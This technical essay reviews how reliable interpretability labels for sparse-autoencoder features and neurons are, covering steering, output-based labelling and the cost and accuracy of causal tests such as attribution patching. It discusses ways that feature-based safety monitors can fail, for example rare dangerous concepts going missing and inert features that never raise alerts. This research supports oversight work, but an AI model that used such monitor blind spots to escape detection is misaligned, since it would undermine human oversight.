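A label can fit a feature well even if the feature is not one of the model's own concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often this might happen, first with artificial data. They generated each activation by summing about 20 of 3,200 known directions, then trained four kinds of SAE to recover those directions.

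When some directions were common and others rare, as in real models, all four SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, and almost all the directions they found were common ones. Dangerous subjects are rare in ordinary text, so if real SAEs behave the same way, the features that matter most for safety are among the most likely to be missing or distorted.

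The researchers then trained ordinary SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where nobody knows the true directions, and compared them with restricted versions. One version kept the feature directions fixed at random values, and another did the same for the part of the SAE that determines when each feature activates. In a third, milder version, the directions could change during training, but only within a set distance of their random starting points.

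| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the mild version, which came closest to the ordinary SAE on label scores, the "random" features had learned something, though much less than training normally allows. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Under this rule, a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

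Despite this result, a label for a partly random feature may still predict its activations well, and a monitor could use it. But a label score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an SAE has found real parts of the model when a heavily restricted SAE scores 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone presenting a new SAE should also report results for restricted versions, which would show how much of the score comes from training.

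### Can better methods fix the labels?

Some of the errors are easy to reduce. Puri and colleagues changed one part of the labelling procedure at a time and measured the effect on SAE labels.

| Change | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the explainer's prompt: none → 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Activating texts shown to the explainer: 5 → 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
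| Explainer: GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |

Each change helps a little. The overall gain over Neuronpedia's labels is larger, from 0.43 to 0.57 in clarity, but the researchers had tuned their prompts using these same measures on the same layer, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Very small explainers do much worse. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, clarity fell to 0.39 and purity to 0.35.

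A test needs near misses, which are texts that closely resemble the activating ones but lack the concept in the label, because more of the same evidence will not show what a feature does on texts that nobody thought to include. Huang and colleagues used near misses to test the "small or minor changes" neuron. They replaced "negligible" with "drastic" in sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy", and the neuron still fired. A language model can write such pairs from the label alone, so the test costs about as much to run as an ordinary detection test. Near misses will usually lower a label's score, and they improve the label only if the explainer is then given the failures and writes a new label.

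Vague wording also causes errors. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues cite "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another label is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". If the neuron fires on 1994, it is unclear whether the label is wrong. Measuring a label's accuracy requires first deciding what it covers, and in practice the scorer decides, perhaps differently each time.

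One remedy for vague labels is to write them in a restricted language with fixed meanings, or as short programs that accept or reject a text. The 2023 results offer weak evidence that this would help. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, which a program can check exactly, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. But neurons that respond to spelling may be easier to describe, so we can't attribute the whole difference to exact wording. The approach is also less useful for safety, because a label such as "an attempt to mislead the user" is much harder to turn into a program than "contains a year from 1980 to 1989".

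### Are most neurons legible after all?

All of this assumes that the parts of a model are hard to describe. Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's 2023 labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most are not. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for neurons with several unrelated meanings.

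The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate. When he first studied the model's last layer, he found almost no legible neurons. He estimates that 99–100% are legible after ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data.

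He attributes most of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training, starting with one meaning and adding others that grow out of it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take strong positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By comparison, the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023 by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what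 one treats as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

That differs from the 2023 test, in which any activation above zero counted. The two results may be compatible, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and still respond weakly to many other things.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* examines whether neurons have describable functions, which is a slightly different question from whether cheap labels describe them. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions until Cammarata's team noticed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. Their tool had used only the words before each activation. So a neuron can have a clear function and still get a poor label from a standard tool.

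*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, tested labels on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. AI agents wrote the labels after running experiments on each neuron. Given only a label, a judge model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Agents could also use the labels to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence against overreach, at least for the centre of a neuron's meaning.

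In the most demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, measured how much this damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had guessed from the neuron's label. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers judged repairable.

Even with 95% accuracy, a monitor that relies on these labels could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't, and that the neuron fires in one passage out of 100. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron. The real share could be much higher or lower, depending on how the errors are split between the two groups, and a test with near misses would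 help to show which.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) examines transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a whole layer's computation with sparse features. In support of Cammarata, it found that many of these features were effectively single neurons, and that the strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as the transcoder's.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is harder to fit with his view. It trained a model in which only a few neurons can be active at once, then had GPT-4o mini label 100 of the neurons and use each label to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Half of the texts did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The labels gave 0.866, which was 43% better than in an ordinary model of equal quality, so the ordinary model scored about 0.61. If neurons in ordinary models are already clean, quick labels from a cheap explainer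 don't capture that, at least in the ordinary model tested here. The agents in Goodfire's study may have succeeded because they ran experiments, which is a more expensive way to write a label.

Several researchers think Cammarata claims too much. The news summary reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors in 2023, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his objection that the work stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims further than he does, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

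Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of their model's expert-neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If 2–4% of the largest model's needed neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, it would use roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons on every token. inneratom-ai has not yet published its test of the 90% claim itself.

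Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, many safety controls don't read neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't pack in unrelated concepts, partly because the interference would create too much noise. But she expects such packing in the model's running state, which carries information between layers and needs much more compression. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on that running state. Clean neurons would do little to improve labels for features found there, unless engineers rebuilt their controls to use neurons instead.

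## Do labels say what a feature does to the model's output?

A label written from the texts that activate a feature correctly describes the feature's effect on the output only when that effect happens to resemble the input. This may be one reason why the neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by label mostly did no better than random ones at changing GPT-2 XL's answers.

### Reading a concept and writing it

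An SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights determine which activations the feature responds to, and the decoder weights are the direction it adds to the model's running state when it is active. SAE training doesn't require the words that activate a feature to be the words it makes more likely.

Later layers can also use a feature's information for many purposes. For example, after reading the word "primary", a model needs to keep track of that word to predict "school", even though it is unlikely to output "primary" again.

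*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma-2 models. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it does not make the model write "primary". When the researchers amplified it while the model continued the sentence "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher at medium strength and repeated "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary".

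Amplifying a feature in layer 22 by the right amount made the model write "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". But the tokens that activate this feature most strongly included none of the hair-related words it promotes, so a label based on those tokens might not mention hair. An engineer who searched the labels for "hair" could therefore miss this feature, while a search for "primary" would find a feature that makes the model write about schools.

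### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of giving the explainer evidence about outputs. The first, vocabulary projection, is based on the model's last step, which compares the model's running state with a direction for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens that match best become the most likely to come next. Vocabulary projection makes the same comparison using a feature's direction in place of the running state.

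Suppose in the earlier toy case that the token "beach" has the direction (0.5, 1) and "statute" has (1, −1). Tourism, with direction (0.6, 0.8), then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 on "beach" and 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on "statute", so it promotes "beach" and slightly suppresses "statute". In the experiment, GPT-4o mini received the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens for each feature and wrote a label from them. This method requires no texts, but it ignores every layer between the feature and the output, so it predicts the feature's effect rather than measuring it. It worked worst for features in early layers, which have the most layers after them.

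The second method, token change, measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, with and without the feature held at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's score. The explainer then wrote a label from the tokens whose scores changed most.

They compared these labels with ordinary ones using the input and output tests described earlier. The table gives the share of labels that passed, for about 2,000 SAE features from the running state of Gemma-2-2B. The margin of error is about two percentage points.

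| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| Projection and token change | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| Activating texts and projection | 66.9% | 52.0% |
| Activating texts and token change | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| All three in one prompt | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Three separate labels joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

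Each method does best on the test that matches its evidence. Guessing alone would score 33% on the output test, so the pass rate is higher than the share of labels that helped. If the judge recognises the correct set for some labels and guesses for the rest, the 49.2% pass rate for ordinary labels means that about 24% of them helped. For the joined labels, the figure is about 50%.

Combining all the evidence gives the best overall result, mainly because the two tests check different claims and a label needs evidence for both. The ten-point improvement in the *input* score from word lists is harder to explain, but promoted words are often related to activating words, so they probably give the explainer extra clues. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that longer, more informative labels have an advantage because a test sentence needs only one token that activates the feature.

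Labels based on activating texts plus projection passed the output test only 52.0% of the time, less often than labels based on projection alone. The explainer may rely mostly on the activating texts when it has both. Adding token change made a much larger difference, so an engineer who wants to know a feature's effect on the output has some reason to measure it.

Labels that describe inputs better don't solve the problem either. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers also tested labels from Transluce, a research organisation whose method writes several candidate labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These labels had the highest pass rate on the input test, 89.8%, but labels based on outputs still did better on the output test.

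For 100 features, the researchers also compared by hand the label from activating texts (the input label) with the label from projection (the output label), using only labels that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues found less agreement, with matching descriptions for about 29% of their features, but both studies relied on judgement about what counts as the same concept.

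### Which output labels are cheap?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that vocabulary projection for all the neurons in Gemma-2-2B takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, which means running the model on 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, the sample that Neuronpedia uses. The estimate leaves out the computation the explainer needs to write a label, which both methods require.

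They estimate that token change takes even less computation, nearly 400 times less than collecting texts. But this estimate appears to cover only two runs of the model, enough to label one feature. Running the model on Neuronpedia's sample takes 3.2 million tokens and records the activations of every feature at once. Token change takes 1,024 tokens per feature, because the researchers have to amplify features one at a time. By this count, token change takes less computation than collecting texts for a shortlist of up to about 3,100 features. It would take more for a whole model, since a dictionary of 16,000 features at one layer would already require about five times as much.

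Output evidence can also help with features that the usual procedure can't label. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning that they never activate on the collected texts. The researchers took 1,850 of these and wrote prompts using the words that the features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the running state, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers, where the model's neurons are. Most of the successful prompts were unlike ordinary writing, with a single token after the start-of-text marker, but an engineer who searched only ordinary labels would have missed these features entirely.

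Both methods can describe only effects that appear as particular words, such as "hair" or "explosives". They work less well for a feature that affects where a sentence ends, and probably also for one that makes an answer subtly misleading, since no list of words is typical of misleading answers.

The output test has a limitation too, because a label can pass it and still describe an effect that hardly ever occurs when the model runs normally. The researchers amplified each feature enough to change the next-word probabilities by a fixed amount. This makes the comparison between features fair, but a feature may need unrealistically strong amplification to change them that much.

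### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores, neither of which requires a written label. They start with the 20 tokens that rank highest when they project the feature onto the vocabulary.

The **input score** is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. It is the share of these sentences whose most strongly activating token is among the 20 tokens. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 and the "hair" feature scores 0.

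For the **output score**, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next word, and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost exactly 1 for any token with a substantial probability. In practice, the score measures how likely the model becomes to write one of the feature's own words. The "hair" feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature scores 0.000005.

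A low output score means only that a feature doesn't produce the words its projection predicts, which is a good reason not to use those words as a guide to switching it off. A feature that scores near zero can still affect the output. The "primary" feature made the model write "school", which was not among the feature's five highest-ranked tokens.

The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, perhaps because they represent intermediate steps not directly connected to any word. Few features scored high on both, and some of those made the model write different words from the ones that activated them. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

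Choosing features by output score improved steering. The researchers tested this on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods in which a judge model rates whether the text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, for a combined score from 0 to 2. They report scores two to three times higher than those AxBench's creators had published for SAEs. A fairer comparison is with the researchers' own unfiltered features, which already beat the published scores, so the gain from filtering is smaller.

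| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published scores | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter therefore raised the average by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. An engineer wouldn't see quite this gain, because removing a feature from the test also removes the concept it was supposed to produce. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed. In the sample from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, so the feature for a particular concept an engineer needs to control may be among those removed.

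Even so, a low score is a useful warning to look for another feature before relying on the label. Scoring each feature takes one run on a prompt of about five tokens, so scoring 16,000 features would take about 80,000 tokens, far fewer than collecting activating texts.

Poor labels can make steering less effective. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with methods in which each feature stands for a single vocabulary word, so nobody has to write a label. The word-based methods were better at getting the model to produce simple concepts. The researchers attribute this partly to the high error rate of SAE labels, but the methods also use different features, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to labels.

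### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If labels were a good guide to effects, an SAE whose features are easy to label should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

They gave each SAE an interpretability score, which is the average accuracy of its labels in a detection test. They also gave it a steering score, based on 100 of its features and the same kind of ratings as AxBench. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

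tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the better labels was also better at steering in about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

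The relationship varied with sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative value was within the range expected by chance. Interpretability may therefore be a better guide for very sparse SAEs, but each group contained only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features. Their rule, called Δ Token Confidence, amplifies one feature and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. For the k most likely tokens, they calculate

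C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₖ) / k

and select the features that change C the most in either direction. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives C = 1.24. If amplifying a feature changes the top three probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.03, C rises to 2.20. The feature's score is the difference, 0.96. A feature that leaves the probabilities alone scores zero, however good its label is.

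This rule uses neither the label nor the words the feature is supposed to promote, but selecting features with it improved the steering score by an average of 52.52% over selecting them by Arad and colleagues' output score.

| Average steering score (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
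| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages for the three models imply smaller gains, of 41%, 37% and 13%. The headline figure may be an average of percentages for individual SAEs, which would give a lot of weight to SAEs that started with very low scores. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could make their rule look better than it is. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. The rule finds features that have some effect on the output when steered, which is necessary for control, but it doesn't show what that effect is.

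After this selection, the relationship with interpretability disappeared, with tau falling to −0.069 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. That goes further than their calculation supports, because it compares each SAE's interpretability with its percentage improvement from selection, not with how well its selected features steer. An SAE that starts with a higher score has less room to improve in percentage terms. The result does show that good labels don't predict which SAEs will benefit from better selection.

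A more basic limit is that this study ranks whole SAEs by averages over many features, so it doesn't measure whether an accurate label predicts a feature's effect. One SAE could average slightly better labels and slightly better steering than another even if, within each SAE, the features with the best labels were the worst for steering. Evidence about single features is less encouraging. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work by EleutherAI researchers, who found a weak negative correlation between how well a label predicts activations and how well it describes the feature's effect.

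A later study from the same group suggests that ranking features by their activations is also unreliable. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, looked at methods that steer with the 100 features whose activations best separate good examples from bad ones. They kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with a random selection from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. One reason is that an SAE often splits a concept among several similar features, and some that rank low on activations can still have a strong effect. Adding similar features usually helped, though often by only a point or two. The largest gain was in removing toxic language, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

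### Features that match a concept but never activate

Researchers sometimes identify a feature by its direction instead of its label. They count a known concept as found if a feature's direction is almost identical to the concept's. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether features matched this way also have the expected effect on the model's output.

Bal used a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Because the features were artificial, Bal knew their true directions. Bal trained two SAEs on the model, one well trained and one deliberately weak, matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and then ablated and steered the matches. In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were "causally inert". Each never activated in 500 trials in which its true feature was present,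 so ablating it changed nothing. In the well-trained SAE, two were inert.

The figure of 17 is less alarming than it sounds, because only one of those matches is reported as meeting Bal's usual standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The others were just the closest available in a weak SAE. When Bal retrained that SAE with stricter controls on randomness, 18 of the 22 matches met the standard, and three of those 18 were inert. A weak SAE in a toy model can show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is in the larger and better-trained SAEs that engineers would use. The test also didn't involve written labels.

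The two failures in the well-trained SAE are more instructive, because their directions matched almost perfectly (similarities above 0.999). In each case, the toy model had stored two features as exact opposites, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the SAE learned one direction for both. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE feature activated for one of the pair and stayed at zero for the other. Better training would not fix this, since a better SAE would only learn the shared direction more precisely.

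These matches did nothing when Bal tried to read the missing concept from them, but they did affect the model's output. Pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction strongly increased the missing concept, by 200 to 300 times as much as it changed the other concepts on average. The "primary" feature had the opposite limitation, since it detects a word but doesn't make the model write it. An engineer could use one of these matches to produce the concept, but a monitor built on it would never raise an alert.

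Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser standard for a match. Only seven met it, and one of those was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert features could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. But checking whether a feature activates when its concept is present takes only a few prompts, so an engineer can do it for every feature that a monitor will use.

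## What does a causal test cost, and how reliable is it?

Causal tests take many runs because an engineer has to change features one at a time, whereas a single run records the activations of all of them.

The tests all have the same form. The engineer chooses an output measure M, such as the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. Let a be the value of the part being tested on prompt x, and let r be a reference value that replaces it. Then

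effect = M(x, with a set to r) − M(x)

The tests differ in where r comes from. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen text. Activation patching uses the part's value on a second prompt, which usually differs from the first in one respect.

### One test, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a feature helps a model choose "Mary" in the earlier sentence about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to". The output measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With invented numbers, a patching test works like this:

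1. Run the model on the sentence. The measure is 2.5, and the feature's value is 3.0.
2. Run the model on a second sentence, which ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is "John". The feature's value is now 0.4.
3. Run the first sentence again. At the feature's layer, add (0.4 − 3.0) times the feature's direction to the model's running state, and let the later layers continue from there.
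4. Read the measure again. If it is now 1.9, the effect is 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6.

So the feature's value on this sentence, compared with its value on the other one, shifts the output towards "Mary" by 0.6. To zero-ablate the feature instead, the engineer would skip the second step and subtract 3.0 times the direction. The first two runs can be reused for every feature, so each further test takes one more run.

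### Testing every feature

Testing each of 16,384 features on each of 1,600 prompts takes 16,384 × 1,600 = 26,214,400 runs, plus 1,600 runs without any change.

Zero-ablation needs far fewer runs, because most features are already at zero on any given token and setting them to zero changes nothing. The number of active features depends on the SAE. The 65,536-feature SAE mentioned earlier has about 160 active on a typical token, and those that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained included some with about 50 and others with about 520. With 160 active features, testing those active on one token of each prompt takes 160 × 1,600 = 256,000 runs, or about 1% of the full number. The same test takes 80,000 runs with 50 active features and 832,000 with 520.

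An engineer who wants to remove a feature from the whole prompt has to test every feature active on any token. A 20-token prompt could have up to 3,200 of these, for a total of 5.1 million runs, though the real number would be lower because the same features recur across tokens. With mean ablation, the engineer can't skip inactive features, because the method would raise them to their averages. With patching, the engineer can skip only some of them, because a feature at zero on one prompt may be active on the other.

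Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested neurons in Gemma-2-9B one at a time. They ran 5,664 tests in 21.84 seconds on one task and 2,416 in 16.37 seconds on another, or roughly 150 to 260 tests a second. At those speeds, 26.2 million runs would take 28 to 49 hours, and 256,000 would take 16 to 29 minutes.

Testing one layer exhaustively is therefore practical for a model of this size. But *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for all 42 layers of this model, and testing them all would take 7 to 12 weeks. Larger models and longer prompts would multiply that time.

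Another way to save runs is to switch off many parts together and look more closely only at the groups that have an effect. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, found 97.0% of the strongest neurons this way, using 2.14% of the runs needed to test each one. At that rate, 26.2 million runs would fall to about 561,000. The method saves this much only when a few parts have large effects and most have almost none.

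### Estimating many effects from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effects without changing anything. It relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes. If δ = r − a is the change that a patch would make, the Taylor expansion of the output measure around a is

M(a + δ) = M(a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + ...

where g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

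effect ≈ g·δ

In the example above, δ is 0.4 − 3.0 = −2.6. If the gradient were 0.2, the estimate would be −0.52, close to the true effect of −0.6.

The method saves computation because one backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, gives the gradient for every part of the model at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many parts the model has.

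| Method, for 16,384 features and 1,600 prompts | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Every feature on every prompt | 26.2 million |
| Group testing, at 2.14% of that | 561,000 |
| Zero-ablation of about 160 active features on one token | 256,000 |
| Attribution patching | 4,800 |

However, attribution patching assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between a and r. Suppose the output measure depends on a feature's value as M = 4a − a², which rises ever more slowly and levels off at a = 2. If the feature's value is 1.5, the gradient is 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, so the estimated effect of setting it to zero is 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5. The true effect is −3.75. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too, although the true effect is −4.

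The gradient can also be zero for every part at once. This happens when researchers measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from their original values. That distance is zero before any change and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using the difference between two answers' scores instead.

They also compared the estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Even so, attribution patching did better overall than a slower method built on exact tests at recovering the sets of connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It may therefore produce a useful shortlist even when the individual estimates are poor, but an engineer who wants to know how much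 damage an edit will do needs more accurate estimates.

### Correcting the estimates

One way to improve the estimate is to keep the second-order term as well. In the example with the feature at 1.5, this term is ½ × (−1.5)² × (−2) = −2.25. Adding it to the first-order estimate of −1.5 gives the true change, −3.75. The result is exact only because the example is quadratic, and in a real model the estimate would still leave out higher-order terms.

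*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests this correction on 14 combinations of model and task. It also tests splitting a large change into five smaller steps and correcting each one. The table shows the average error for the five parts with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
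| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia, the single step more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for a second-order expansion to describe. Using five steps fixed this. On factual recall, however, the error was still between 32% and 64% after five steps across all five models tested. This is more worrying, because an engineer trying to remove dangerous knowledge would most need accuracy on facts. The subject matter may not be the only reason for the gap, since the prompts were also changed in different ways, with a random word in the factual task and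 swapped names in the other.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the example, the score is 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. They recommend treating any estimate that scores above about 0.3 as suspect. On Pythia, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were wrong by that much.

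The warning score can identify parts whose effects attribution patching underestimates. One attention head in GPT-2, a component that moves information between tokens, ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, and the correction raised the head to 12th.

The compute needed for the correction is harder to justify. Attribution patching gets every gradient from one backward pass, but the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each part it corrects. An exact test of the same part needs only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged parts gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. But the warning score uses the same second-order term as the correction, so this figure appears to leave out the compute needed to decide which parts to flag. An engineer with a short list of doubtful parts would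 probably do better to test them exactly.

The October 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues uses exact tests, and also uses their results to correct the estimates for untested parts. On a single prompt, it first tests a small sample of parts from across the range of estimated effects. It then shifts every untested estimate by the median error in the sample. If the sampled errors were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, each untested estimate would shift by 0.2, and the one extreme error would not distort the rest. The method uses the remaining tests on the parts with the largest estimated effects.

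This method ran exact tests on 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time testing only the largest estimates. On two larger models, the reduction was 11% to 24%. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers based the shift on the parts with the largest estimates instead, the error went up in eight of nine settings.

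They also looked at average effects over many prompts. The error for a given part tends to be the same on each prompt. On factual completion, a correction learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79%, without any exact tests on the new prompts. This is encouraging because the second-order correction helped least on this kind of task, although the two studies measured error differently. But on the Mary and John task, the same method raised the error for one model by 52%. Where the correction helped, the researchers estimate that it took 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it had used, so it might or might not be worthwhile for the 1,600 prompts in the example.

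### Backup parts can hide an effect

All these corrections use the exact test as the ground truth. An exact test shows what happens to one output on one prompt when one part of the model is set to one value. Engineers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model relies on that part, and an exact test can mislead them about that.

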